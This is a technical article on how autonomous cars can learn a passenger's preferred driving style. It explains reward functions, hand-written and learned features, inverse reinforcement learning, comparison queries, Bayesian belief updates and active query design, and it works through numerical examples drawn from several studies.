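# Driving style as a test case for learning human preferences about robot motion

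## Why driving is used to study what people want from a moving robot

A robot that works near people can usually do the same job in several acceptable ways, and people disagree about which one they like. Researchers study how a robot can learn what its own user wants. Much of this research uses cars, because a self-driving car is a robot with its user sitting inside, and nearly every trip leaves it some freedom in how to drive.

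Suppose a car on a motorway catches up with a slower one while a third car approaches from behind in the overtaking lane. The first car could brake gently, let the third car pass and then pull out. It could accelerate and pull out first. Or it could stay behind the slow car, at a long or short distance. Each of these is safe if the car does it properly. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) describes nearly the same case, in which a user who puts safety far above speed would want the car to wait and merge behind, and a user who likes to make quick progress would want it to merge in front. Physics and traffic law rule out some manoeuvres, but the choice among the rest depends on the passenger's preference, which is what researchers want the car to learn.

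### The basic concepts

A trajectory is the path a car takes over a short period, together with its speed at each moment. Waiting for the third car is one trajectory, and pulling out ahead of it is another. A driving style is the set of choices a person or system habitually makes among acceptable ways to drive, such as how fast to go, how closely to follow and how to brake. The most commonly used scale of style runs from defensive (larger gaps, lower speeds) to aggressive (smaller gaps, higher speeds).

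A feature is a number computed from a trajectory, such as the car's average speed or its closeness to other cars. A reward function is a rule that scores trajectories so that the car can choose the one with the highest score. It usually multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights represent one user's preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulling out first saves eight seconds and leaves a gap of 15 metres to the third car, while waiting saves no time and leaves 40 metres. If each second saved earns one point and each metre of gap earns 0.2 points, pulling out scores 11 points and waiting scores 8. If the weight on the gap rises to 0.5, waiting scores 20 points and pulling out scores 15.5, so the car waits.

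People can't simply tell researchers how much weight they give each thing they care about when driving, because they don't know. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a driver trades off on a highway: a safe following distance, room from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for "driving well".

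Researchers infer the weights of a reward function from demonstrations or comparison queries. A demonstration is a recording of a person driving. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the reward function from demonstrations by searching for weights under which the recorded driving scores better than the alternatives. A comparison query requires less of a person, who sees two trajectories, often from the same starting position, and chooses the better one.

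### What makes driving convenient, and what the convenience costs

A car's motion can be described with few variables. The simulator that Basu used describes the car with four numbers (two coordinates, a heading and a speed), which change through two controls, steering and acceleration. Someone demonstrating a motion with a robot arm has to coordinate all its joints at once. However, the simulator needs only four numbers because it treats the car as a single point. It therefore leaves out how a car leans in bends and dips its nose under braking, which a passenger may well care about.

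The features also have everyday names, such as "distance to the car in front", that people understand without training, so researchers can ask users about them directly. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked users after each comparison which feature was most responsible for their choice. The list of features may still be incomplete. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge several driving styles, and a few participants considered aspects of the driving that the researchers had not measured. A reward function can't express a preference about a feature it leaves out, however its weights are set.

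Most adults seem to have opinions about driving, which makes it easy to recruit participants, but those opinions may not be accurate. In one study of driving styles, the 15 participants were students with driving licences, nearly all of them between 18 and 24. On each driving task, between 46 and 67 percent of them failed to pick out their own driving from the styles on offer. The sample is too small and young to tell us much about drivers in general, but the result is reason enough to be careful with what people report about themselves.

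Driving appeals to robotics researchers in large part because other road users make it interactive. Whether a driver should pull out depends on what another car does, which may in turn depend on whether the driver has started to pull out. Yet experimenters often remove this feedback to keep the problem manageable. In the comparison queries of Basu and colleagues, the only other car follows a preset path whatever the user's car does. Such queries can reveal how much room a person wants, but not how that person would like the car to respond to a driver who refuses to let it in. Basu later took up that problem, reasoning that the same passenger may want a cooperative car at first and a pushier one after somebody has cut in.

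Simulation is cheap and safe, and it lets researchers prepare many driving examples in advance. Basu and colleagues combined 19 plausible reward functions with 40 traffic scenes to create a pool of 7,000 queries before questioning any participants. Producing that many pairs of manoeuvres with real vehicles would be impractical. Researchers can also reuse each other's simulated roads. *Designed for Flexibility* (2017) presents a highway simulator built for work on inverse reinforcement learning, with test scenes modelled on published experiments from 2004, 2010 and 2016. However, simulation on a screen doesn't let people feel the car move. In the study of driving styles, participants sat at a steering wheel in front of a classroom projection screen, and Basu and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of motion may have limited participants' sense of speed. This limitation matters because speed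 is one of the main differences between defensive and aggressive styles.

Unlike some laboratory tasks, driving is useful outside the laboratory. Engineers who build a self-driving car have to give it some driving style, even if unintentionally, and a passenger who dislikes that style may stop trusting the car. Driving also affects people whose preferences the experiment ignores. When the car pulls out in front of another car, the gap affects the other driver too, but no one has asked that driver to compare two trajectories. Even if a method learns its user's preference perfectly, that doesn't settle how far a car on a public road should follow it.

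### From demonstrations to comparisons

Early work relied on demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that blindly following a recorded trajectory fails on a highway, because the traffic is different every time. They proposed learning a reward function and using it to compute how to drive, instead of the more obvious approach of copying a driver's actions directly.

Their method starts by totaling each feature over the demonstration, counting later moments a little less. This gives a list of totals, μ. Then it repeats two steps. First it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every way of driving found so far by the widest margin. Next it computes the best way of driving for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny margin, ε.

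The reason this works is short. If w is the list of weights, the expected reward of any way of driving is w · μ. Suppose the car's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. Then for any weights of length at most 1,

|w · μ(car) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(car) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε.

The car therefore does nearly as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, even though nobody knows what that standard is. Abbeel and Ng were explicit that their algorithm guarantees only this performance and need not recover the true weights. In general, many reward functions fit the same demonstration. One that scores every trajectory zero fits all demonstrations, because no alternative scores higher. This is a technical nuisance for somebody who wants a good imitation, but a serious gap for somebody who wants to know what a person prefers.

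To test the method on driving, one of the authors drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style meant avoiding collisions first and then favouring the right lane, while the "nasty" style meant hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the results and selected one for each style. In the nice style, the demonstrator and the learned driver both spent 60 percent of the time in the right lane. As expected, the learned weight on collisions was negative for the nice style (−0.077) and positive for the nasty one (+0.234).

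Abbeel and Ng concluded that the algorithm could mimic every style, at least qualitatively. But they had no true reward function to check this against, and a researcher had acted out the "preferences". The simulation also left out the most ordinary response to a slow car ahead, slowing down, because the car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than everything around it. Even the nice demonstrator spent about 7 percent of the time driving beside the road.

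Later researchers turned to people's actual driving. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, used inverse reinforcement learning to learn individual styles from recorded drives. Because the weights were now meant to describe a particular person, the old assumption that people want a car to drive the way they drive became much more important.

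The 15 students tended to prefer a driving style more defensive than their own. A passenger cannot correct a mistake, so the same short gap may feel quite different to a passenger than to the driver. Horswill and McKenna had reported in 1999 that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. The assumption that people want a car to drive as they do still has some support, since backseat drivers, as Basu and colleagues note, seem to want the driver to do what they would do.

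If people drive differently from how they want to be driven, more data on their driving will not help. Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning allow for random errors by drivers, which average out over a long recording. But if a person always drives closer to the car in front than they would like to be driven, the difference is consistent, and a longer recording only makes the program more confident in the wrong weights.

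In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) raised a different objection, that some demonstrations are hard to give. One of their examples is an aggressive manoeuvre, which a person might enjoy as a passenger but be unable to perform. They applied comparison queries to driving, which only require the user to recognise the better of two trajectories. This also suits people who, as Basu and colleagues put it, might not know what they want until they see it.

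An answer to a comparison query shows only which of two trajectories a person prefers, whereas a recorded drive contains thousands of small decisions. Basu notes that learning a complicated reward function from comparisons can take more than 1,000 answers, which is more than any passenger will tolerate. People can also choose only between the trajectories they are shown, so if both are too aggressive for someone, their answer shows only which one they dislike less.

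Some recent work still learns driving style from demonstrations. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark for personalised driving systems, infers style from users' own trajectories and reports that the learned styles closely match the recorded ones. This is good evidence that a system can drive like its user, but it does not show whether the user would enjoy the ride. *STAGE* (2026) instead learns style from pairs of driving records and lets the user change a style value while the system is running.

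### Two meanings of "simulated"

The word "simulation" appears often in this literature and has two meanings. Basu and colleagues report testing their queries "in simulation and on real users", where "simulation" means that a program answered the queries. Basu describes "user studies in a simulated driving environment", in which people gave the answers and a computer generated the driving.

A simulated user is a program that answers queries using weights the experimenter has set. Because the experimenter knows the true weights, they can measure exactly how far off the learned weights are. But both the preferences and the way the answers reflect them are built into the program from the experimenter's assumptions. A success with simulated users therefore shows that the method would work if real people fit those assumptions.

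Driving is simulated when the car and the road are simulated, no matter who is judging them. The simulation can be as simple as a small picture of two cars seen from above, or as elaborate as a seat with a wheel and pedals in front of a large screen. Equipment that lets a real person experience simulated driving is called a driving simulator. The person's opinions are real, but they might not hold the same opinions at 110 kilometres an hour on an actual motorway.

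The two substitutions often occur together. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car updates a passenger's weights by comparing emotion scores from different trips, on the assumption that the passenger prefers the trip with the higher average. In the experiments, those scores come from programmed passenger profiles rather than real people.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses an even simpler stand-in for a person: lap time. It teaches a fast style in a racing game from pairs of recorded laps and labels the faster lap in each pair as preferred. This is reasonable for speed, which a stopwatch measures better than a spectator can judge, but timing can't determine whether a passenger would rather wait behind a slow car than pass it.

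## How a driving style is written as a reward function

Researchers have to describe driving in numbers before anyone can compare two trajectories. Several research groups have used the same small driving task to do this. Sadigh and colleagues used it in 2017 to learn from comparison queries. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) takes the task from their work. The task leaves out a great deal about driving, and some of the results below depend on these omissions.

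### Two cars on a short stretch of road

In the version that Katz and colleagues used, the user's car and one other car share a three-lane road. Eight numbers describe the scene at any moment: the two coordinates, heading and speed of each car. In every query, the other car moves from the right-hand lane into the middle one in exactly the same way. This leaves open only where the user's car should be in the meantime and how fast it should go.

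Basu gives the equations for the motion of the user's car, where x and y are its coordinates, ψ is its heading, v is its speed, u₁ is the steering, u₂ is the acceleration and μ is the friction. A dot over a symbol stands for its rate of change.

ẋ = v cos ψ,  ẏ = v sin ψ,  ψ̇ = v u₁,  v̇ = u₂ − μv

Under the equations for x and y, the car moves in the direction it points. The equation for heading means that the same steering turns a fast car more quickly than a slow one, and a stationary car not at all. The equation for speed means that the car slows down unless it keeps accelerating a little.

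A starting position and a list of steering and acceleration values determine a trajectory. The drives are short, so the lists are too, which makes it practical for a computer to search for good trajectories and for a person to watch many of them. But some habits, such as how often someone changes lanes on an open motorway, only show over a longer drive, so a user can't express them by choosing between two brief clips.

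*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) codes driving much more coarsely. The car is on a crowded highway and has five possible actions: move left, move right, go slower, go faster or do nothing. The preferences concern the choice of lane, lane changes, the range of speeds, acceleration and following distance. These are closer to what people usually mean by driving style than anything in the two-car task. But a lane change is a single action, so there is little room for a preference between gradual and sharp ones. A simulated user supplied the answers in that experiment.

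### Scoring a trajectory

The standard reward function is a weighted sum of features. The program works it out at each moment t from a list of features φ and a list of weights θ, and the reward for the whole trajectory is the total over all its moments. Since the weights stay the same throughout, the program can total the features first and apply the weights afterwards:

R = Σₜ θ · φ(xₜ) = θ · Σₜ φ(xₜ) = θ · Φ

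Here Φ is the list of feature totals for the trajectory.

This example uses invented numbers and two features, speed and closeness to the other car. Overtaking a slow car scores 0.9 for speed and 0.6 for closeness, while following it scores 0.5 and 0.1. One user has a weight of 1 for speed and −2 for closeness. The negative weight means that this user dislikes being close.

- Overtaking: 1 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.3
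- Following: 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3

This user prefers to follow. Another user has the weights (2, −1).

- Overtaking: 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.2
- Following: 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9

This user prefers to overtake. Both users like speed and dislike closeness, and they differ only in how they trade one off against the other. Overtaking raises speed by 0.4 and closeness by 0.5, so a user will want to overtake if their weight on speed is more than 1.25 times their weight on closeness, ignoring the minus sign.

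Only the ratio between the weights matters for this choice. If a user's weights all double, every reward doubles and the ranking of the trajectories stays the same. The overall size of the weights matters when the choice model predicts how reliably someone will answer.

To drive according to a reward function, the car has to find a trajectory that scores well. This is harder than scoring one, because a search that improves a trajectory in small steps can get stuck. For example, waiting behind the other car may score higher than every slight variation on waiting but lower than passing. Katz and colleagues therefore started their search from ten random points each time they needed a pair of trajectories for a query. To find each user's favourite at the end of the study, they scored 10,000 trajectories and took the best one.

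Because the formula adds up separate moments, their order doesn't affect the total. Being moderately close to another car for several seconds can add up to the same penalty as being dangerously close for one. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) instead define features over the whole trajectory, such as the smallest distance to the nearest car, which captures a single dangerous moment. These features can still go into a weighted sum, so researchers can choose either kind.

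### A typical set of features

Basu uses seven features for driving. The researcher chooses the constant c, which can differ from row to row.

| Feature | What it depends on | How its value changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | Distance d from the middle of the lane | Highest in the middle, falling off as exp(−c·d²) |
| Road edge | Distance from the edge of the road | A penalty that grows towards the edge and is largest at the edge and beyond it |
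| Heading | Angle between the car and the road | Measures how well the car lines up with the road |
| Other cars | Distance to each other car | Highest at the other car, falling off more slowly along that car's direction of travel than to its sides |
| Speed | Speed v | Rises gently towards a maximum speed, as exp(−c·(v − v_max)²) |
| Right lane | Position across the road | Highest in the right-hand lane |
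| No reversing | Direction of motion | A penalty for driving backwards |

The weighted sum is linear in the features, but the features are nonlinear functions of position and speed. The researcher chooses these functions before any user answers a question.

In the version that Katz and colleagues used, the feature for other cars is −exp[−(7a² + 3b²)]. Here a is the distance between the two cars across the road and b is the distance along it, in units where neighbouring lanes are 0.17 apart. If the other car is directly ahead at a distance of 0.5, the feature is −0.47. At a distance of 1 it is −0.05, and at 1.5 it is −0.001. Doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises the reward much more than widening it further, which has almost no effect unless the user's weight is enormous. Driving alongside a car in the next lane gives −0.82, close to the −1 for two cars in the same spot. A user may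 feel quite differently about these cases, but changing the weight only makes the whole curve taller or flatter without changing its shape.

The speed feature has a similar problem. Katz and colleagues use −(v − 1)², where 1 is the car's full speed, and allow only weights of zero or more. Speeding up toward full speed therefore never lowers this feature's contribution to the reward, so no allowed weight can represent a user who would be happiest at 80 percent of full speed.

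Most of the seven features also have little to do with style. A car that leaves the road, points sideways or drives backwards is driving badly by anyone's standards, so the features that rule this out do little to distinguish one competent driver from another. Only speed, room around other cars and perhaps the choice of lane do that. None of the seven measures how hard the car brakes or accelerates, although sharp braking is one of the first things a passenger would complain about. Basu concedes that the hand-written features concentrate on legal driving, which is a small part of the range of possible reward functions.

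Most combinations of weights, however, don't describe a sane driver, so the bad ones have to be ruled out. When Basu and colleagues drew reward functions at random for their experiments, they had to throw out those that gave the car an incentive to crash. The car can't drive at all without the features for legal driving, but a program may use most of its questions to learn that the user wants to stay on the road.

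Katz and colleagues report that the participants in the 2017 study by Sadigh and colleagues ended up with similar reward functions, and that the best trajectories for different participants were almost indistinguishable. People may want much the same thing from a car, or they may differ in ways that the features don't measure. Either would lead to similar weights, so the weights alone can't show which explanation is right.

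### When a feature is missing

Katz and colleagues tried to settle the question by having a program learn an additional feature for each user. They kept four hand-written features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and added a fifth, which a small neural network computes. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers that a program tunes on examples. This one takes the car's position across the road, distance to the other car, heading and speed as inputs. Its output lies between −1 and 1, so its scale is similar to the other features', and it has its own weight in the weighted sum.

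Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparison queries, which a program chose based on their earlier answers. Every query compared two trajectories, each of which was the best one for some set of weights. The researchers chose this approach after seeing that a program that simply picks the most informative query can produce comparisons that are technically informative but don't reveal anything about driving style. In one such query, the user had to choose between a car that repeatedly hits the other vehicle and a car that leaves the road and backs up.

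All participants then answered the same 75 test queries. For each person, the researchers trained the network on the first 70 of the earlier answers and used the next 30 to select the best 5 of 40 training runs. They trained the network's formula and the weights together, because a new feature can change how much the old ones should count. Then they checked how often the resulting reward functions predicted the person's test answers.

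Adding the extra feature to the hand-written ones made predictions 2 to 21 percent more accurate for 14 of the 15 participants. The exception was user 3, for whom the hand-written features already gave the highest accuracy in the study. In general, the extra feature helped least for people whose answers the four hand-written features already predicted well. Four features therefore seem to be enough for some people but not for others.

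The feature the network learned for user 1 peaks sharply when the car points straight down the road. The hand-written heading feature drops less for small deviations, and it scores a car facing backwards much worse than one facing sideways, while the learned feature scores the two almost the same. The learned feature also drops near the other car and outside the lanes. It is highest just to the left of the other car, which the researchers interpret as a wish to keep up with traffic.

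At first, this feature was the same whether the other car was in front or behind, an artefact of giving the network only the distance to that car. The researchers added an input that depends on both the gap along the road and the difference in speed, and found that user 1 preferred to be in front. The extra input did not have the same effect for every user.

Much of what the network learned about user 1 concerns heading, lane position and distance to the other car, all of which already had features. It mostly corrected the shapes that the researchers had given those features. It could not have discovered that a user cares about something outside its inputs. For example, it couldn't learn that a passenger hates hard braking, because its inputs include neither braking nor the change in speed from one moment to the next. Researchers using this method still have to guess what might matter, but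 not the formula for it.

The learned features also made the best trajectories differ more between users. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for everyone except user 13, who had often chosen trajectories that go backwards and whose best trajectory began by reversing. With the fifth feature, all the best trajectories except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

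Part of this variety probably reflects personal style, but some of it could come from chance, because the network has about 600 adjustable numbers and learned them from 70 answers. The improvement on the test queries is good evidence that the network learned something real about most participants. It is weaker evidence about the best trajectories, because the participants never rated them. Asking people to pick out their own trajectory from those of other users would have been a more convincing test.

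Katz and colleagues kept the hand-written features partly so that people could still interpret the reward function. Learned features have no everyday names, so users can't answer when a method asks which feature was behind their choice. Basu, whose method depends on such questions, concluded that people should be able to understand the features, and left the balance between this and expressiveness to later research.

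### When people like a middle value

A weighted sum can also fail when every relevant feature is present. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a passenger prefers a two-second gap to the car in front. At one second they feel unsafe, and at three seconds they get annoyed because other cars keep cutting in. If the feature is the length of the gap, no weight makes two seconds the best of the three, because a positive weight favors three seconds and a negative weight favors one.

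The same problem arises with features other than gaps. If one trajectory's features lie exactly halfway between those of two others, its reward under any weighted sum is the average of their rewards. It can therefore tie with the other two, but it can't have a higher reward than both.

A researcher can solve this problem by hand, for example by adding the square of the gap as a second feature. With a gap of g seconds, the weights 4 and −1 give a reward of 4g − g², which is 3 at one second, 4 at two seconds and 3 again at three. Different weights move the peak, so the reward can match each user's favourite gap. But the researcher has to know in advance that this feature needs a square, and preferences can have more complicated shapes than a quadratic.

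Bıyık and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a method for estimating a function without choosing its formula beforehand. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity of two trajectories is roughly exp(−c·D²), where D is the distance between their lists of features, so it is close to 1 for near-identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones. When a user prefers one trajectory to another, the estimated reward rises around the first and falls around the second. The method also measures where the estimate is still uncertain, which helps in choosing the next question.

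The driving experiments used only simulated users. The features were the distance to the other car, the speed, the heading and the distance to the nearest lane centre. In some runs the simulated user's true reward was a weighted sum of these features, and in others it also included their squares and products. With the more complicated rewards, the Gaussian process learned better than a weighted-sum model, whose results varied greatly from run to run. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, as expected, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

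This comparison slightly favors the Gaussian process because it left out a weighted sum with the squares and products as additional features. That sum, with 14 terms in all, could have represented those more complicated rewards exactly. A Gaussian process is useful mainly because researchers don't usually know which squares and products they need, but it needs a lot of computation when there are many features.

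The study's ten human participants taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. Some targets lay in the middle of the robot's range, and no weighted sum of shot speed and angle can rank shots at those targets highest. The Gaussian process predicted people's answers correctly 74 percent of the time, against 62 percent for the weighted sum. It seems quite likely that drivers also prefer middle values, at least for speed and following distance. The mini-golf result can't confirm this, because the researchers designed the task so that middle values would matter.

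### When the weights change with the situation

The models so far give each user one reward function, but a person's preferences can change during a drive. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, by Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, gives the example of people who get impatient behind a slow driver and make drastic manoeuvres that they would usually avoid, because for the moment they care more about getting ahead and less about avoiding a collision. Studies of how people want to be driven bear on whether passengers would want a car to change its driving in the same way. The modelling question is how a reward function could represent such a change.

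If a user lets one car merge and then blocks the next, no single set of weights explains both answers well, so a program that assumes fixed weights will treat the change as a mistake and the user's answers as unreliable. Asking for more comparisons between two trajectories doesn't help much either. Earlier theoretical work had shown that separate comparisons of this kind can identify only one reward function, not a mixture of several.

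The model in Basu's thesis gives each user several modes, which one can think of as moods. Each mode has its own weights. The thesis works with two, such as a cooperative mode and a competitive one. A further list of numbers for each mode, γ, describes how the user gets into it. After each stretch of driving, the model applies these numbers to the features Φ of what has just happened, and the mode with the higher score becomes more likely:

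P(competitive next) = exp(γ_comp · Φ) / [exp(γ_comp · Φ) + exp(γ_coop · Φ)]

If the two scores are equal, each mode has a probability of 50 percent. If the competitive score is higher by 1, the competitive mode has a probability of 73 percent. The model uses probabilities because the user may stay calm even when the competitive score is higher.

The program can't observe which mode the user is in, so when it predicts an answer, it weights each mode by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car has just cut in and there is a 70 percent chance that the user is now in the competitive mode. They would choose to overtake 90 percent of the time in that mode and 20 percent of the time in the cooperative mode. The program then predicts overtaking with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The user's actual answer provides some evidence about the weights in both modes and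 about what makes the user switch between them.

To provoke such changes, Basu built each question from a sequence of clips. The user first watches a clip that sets the mood, then chooses between two continuations of it, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked. A car that cuts in during one part can therefore affect the user's answer in the next.

The general model lets a researcher specify that some changes of mood are more likely than others. For instance, a defensive driver might be more likely to become neutral than to become aggressive straight away. The version Basu tested drops this, so the next mood depends only on the latest stretch of driving and not on the previous mood. A driver who is already furious is therefore no more likely to be furious in the next moment than one who was calm, which surely understates how long anger lasts.

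The simulated users were built with two modes. Basu scored the learned weights by how closely they pointed in the same direction as the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. After 600 carefully chosen questions, with users who answered without error, the scores were 0.84 for one mode's weights, 0.74 for the other's and 0.60 for the numbers that govern the change of mood. Random questions gave 0.85, 0.62 and 0.63, so careful choice helped with only one of the three. Learning was also faster for a mode that the user was in more often. Learning is difficult partly because a program can swap the two sets of weights, along with the numbers for the change of mood, and predict exactly the same answers. Basu imposed an ordering on the modes, which only partly prevented this.

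Six hundred questions are far too many for a real person, so in the study with ten people, Basu first learned a general model from 50 of the story-like questions and started each participant from that model. Afterwards, the participants watched a clip followed by five possible continuations and rated how much they would like to ride in each car. Two continuations were the best under the participant's two learned sets of weights, two came from altered versions of those weights, and one came from random weights.

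People rated the continuations from their learned weights highest. But the two sets of weights were nearly the same for every participant. The average rewards under the two sets differed by 6 to 12 percent, and the ratings did not depend significantly on the mode. In both modes, people strongly disliked being close to other cars and strongly liked speed. Participants differed mostly in how much they cared about the lane centre and the edge of the road.

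The ratings therefore show that the program had learned weights that people liked, but they don't support the idea that those people had two moods. Basu's explanation is that legal driving is such a small part of the possibilities that most of the questions went into learning it, and that telling the modes apart would have taken many more. Basu also admits that the study failed to capture the emotions that make people change their preferences, which seems the likelier reason, because watching a small drawing of a car cut in front of another one is not very annoying. The shared starting point may also have made the results more similar. The study lacked the most useful comparison, with a single set of weights learned from the same people. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents the model again, with driving as its example, and suggests a better way of choosing the questions,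 but this won't help if the clips don't change anyone's mood.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, start from the opposite assumption, that what a person wants often stays the same while the situation changes how much a feature matters. In their example, the distance between a robot's arm and a kitchen stove makes no difference when the stove is off but a large difference when it is hot, though the person values safety equally in both cases.

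They represent this by adjusting each feature before it enters the weighted sum. A small neural network takes the original feature, such as the distance to the stove, and the whole state of the scene, including the stove's heat, and produces an adjusted feature between 0 and 1. When the stove is off, the adjusted feature should be the same at every distance. The weights apply to the adjusted features and don't have to change when somebody turns on the stove.

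Ordinary comparisons have trouble separating a feature's weight from the feature itself. If a user starts to care three times as much about a feature, either the weight or the feature may have tripled. The product is the same either way, so the user makes the same choices. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues get around this by asking a narrower question. The user sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, regardless of which situation they prefer overall, or says that there is no difference.

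The experiments used a simulated robot arm at a table, not a car. With simulated users, the method predicted preferences up to 15 percent better than the alternatives when it learned from only five to ten answers about overall preferences. Twelve people then taught the robot how far from a person to carry a utensil, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. They answered 100 questions for each feature, then rated the original and adjusted features without knowing which was which. They rated the adjusted features higher even when the program had learned from only 25 answers. Ratings improved further with 50 answers and then levelled off.

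The participants also disagreed about what should change with the situation. For the distance from a person, six of the twelve had much the same preference, and the other six described five variations on it. For the distance from the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own version. A manufacturer could start from the common pattern, but that pattern would be wrong for about half of these people.

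For a car, rain would be an obvious equivalent of the hot stove. A passenger who always gives safety the same weight might want a longer gap on a wet road because the gap matters more there. Impatience behind a tractor seems to fit Basu's model better, since the passenger has changed while the road is the same. The distinction matters in practice because a car can measure rain with a sensor but has to guess at impatience. No one has properly tested either idea with drivers in the small two-car task, and that task couldn't test the idea about rain because the eight numbers that describe the scene don't include the weather.

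## How a driving preference is learned from comparisons

A program that learns from comparisons can't observe a user's weights directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible set of weights. In each round, the program shows the user two trajectories, and the user picks the better one. The program then raises the probability of the weights that made this answer likely, lowers the rest, and uses the new probabilities to choose the next pair.

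### From an answer to a belief

Suppose the program knows that its user is one of the two people in the overtake-or-follow example, but not which one. The cautious user, with weights (1, −2) for speed and closeness, gives overtaking a reward of −0.3 and following 0.3. The assertive user, with weights (2, −1), gives overtaking 1.2 and following 0.9. Before the first question, the program assigns each possibility a probability of 0.50.

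If people always picked the trajectory with the higher reward, one answer would identify the user. But people misjudge distances, lose concentration and sometimes hardly care which of the two cars they would ride in. The program therefore needs a choice model, an assumed formula for how likely a person is to pick each trajectory, given the weights. The standard one is

P(A) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

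where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two trajectories. The rationality coefficient, β, stands for how reliably a person picks the trajectory with the higher reward. At β = 0, every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows, mistakes become rarer. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the result, so the model predicts most mistakes where they matter least, between trajectories that the user likes almost equally.

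With β = 5, the assertive user picks overtaking with probability 0.82 and the cautious user with probability 0.05. The program combines these numbers with its earlier belief by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / P(answer)

Here w is a list of weights, and P(answer) is the average probability of the answer over all candidate lists. If the user answers "overtake", the assertive weights get 0.50 × 0.818 = 0.409 and the cautious weights get 0.50 × 0.047 = 0.024. Dividing each by their sum gives the assertive weights a probability of about 0.95. The answer "follow" would lower their probability from 0.50 only to 0.16, because an assertive user slightly prefers overtaking and would choose to follow fairly often.

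The choice of β has a large effect. With β = 1, the answer "overtake" raises the assertive weights only to 0.62. If β is too high, the program draws firm conclusions from an accidental answer, and if it is too low, the program asks more questions than it needs. The answers can't determine β and the size of the weights separately, because doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability the same. Researchers usually limit the length of the weight vector to 1 for this reason.

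The update also treats every answer as independent evidence. If the program asked the same question again and got the same answer, the probability of the assertive weights would rise from 0.95 to above 0.99, even if the user had only remembered the first answer.

Real programs consider infinitely many possible weights, so they can't keep a probability for each. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) instead uses a random sample of 1,000 lists of weights. Its program moves through the possible weights in random steps and spends most of its time among those that explain the answers well, so plausible weights appear often in the sample.

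To speed this up, they replaced the choice model with a simpler formula, min(1, exp(reward of the chosen trajectory − reward of the rejected one)). Weights that agree with the answer get a value of 1, and weights that disagree get a lower value the more strongly they disagree. With β included, the overtaking answer gives the assertive weights a value of 1 and the cautious ones 0.05, which again leads to a belief of about 0.95 in the assertive weights.

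### Designing each question

Choosing questions at random wastes some of the user's time. If earlier answers strongly indicate that the user wants to stay on the road, another question about leaving it adds little information, but random selection will keep producing such questions. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had their program choose each question based on the previous answers, an approach called active learning.

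Their program also generated the questions. It computed the steering and acceleration for both trajectories in each question, subject to the equations of motion, instead of picking two trajectories from a collection. A question could therefore compare any two drives that the simulated car could make from the same starting position.

Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal to compare possible questions. Before a question, the program's beliefs in all the lists of weights add up to 1. When the user answers, the program multiplies its belief in each list by the probability that a user with those weights would give that answer. The total falls below 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. The program then uses Bayes' rule to scale the remaining beliefs so they add up to 1 again.

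In the example, the answer "overtake" leaves 0.409 + 0.024 = 0.43 and so removes 0.57. The answer "follow" removes 0.43. The program doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it scores the question by the smaller number. It then looks for the pair of trajectories that makes this score as large as possible:

max over A and B of min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

E is the average over the program's current belief. The search for a pair of trajectories can get stuck before it reaches the best pair, as can the search for a single good trajectory.

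The program plans only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how far this approach can fall short of the best possible strategy. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate the result, if the program asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. Guaranteeing 95 percent therefore takes about three times as many questions, since ln(20) is about 3.0. The proof does not account for errors from sampling the weights or for searches that get stuck. It also guarantees only how much volume the program removes, which turned out not to be the same as how much it learns.

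Sadigh and colleagues tested the program on the small driving task against a method that did not choose its questions actively and another that did not synthesise them. Their program approached the true reward function faster than either. They measured progress by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights, which became the usual measure in later studies.

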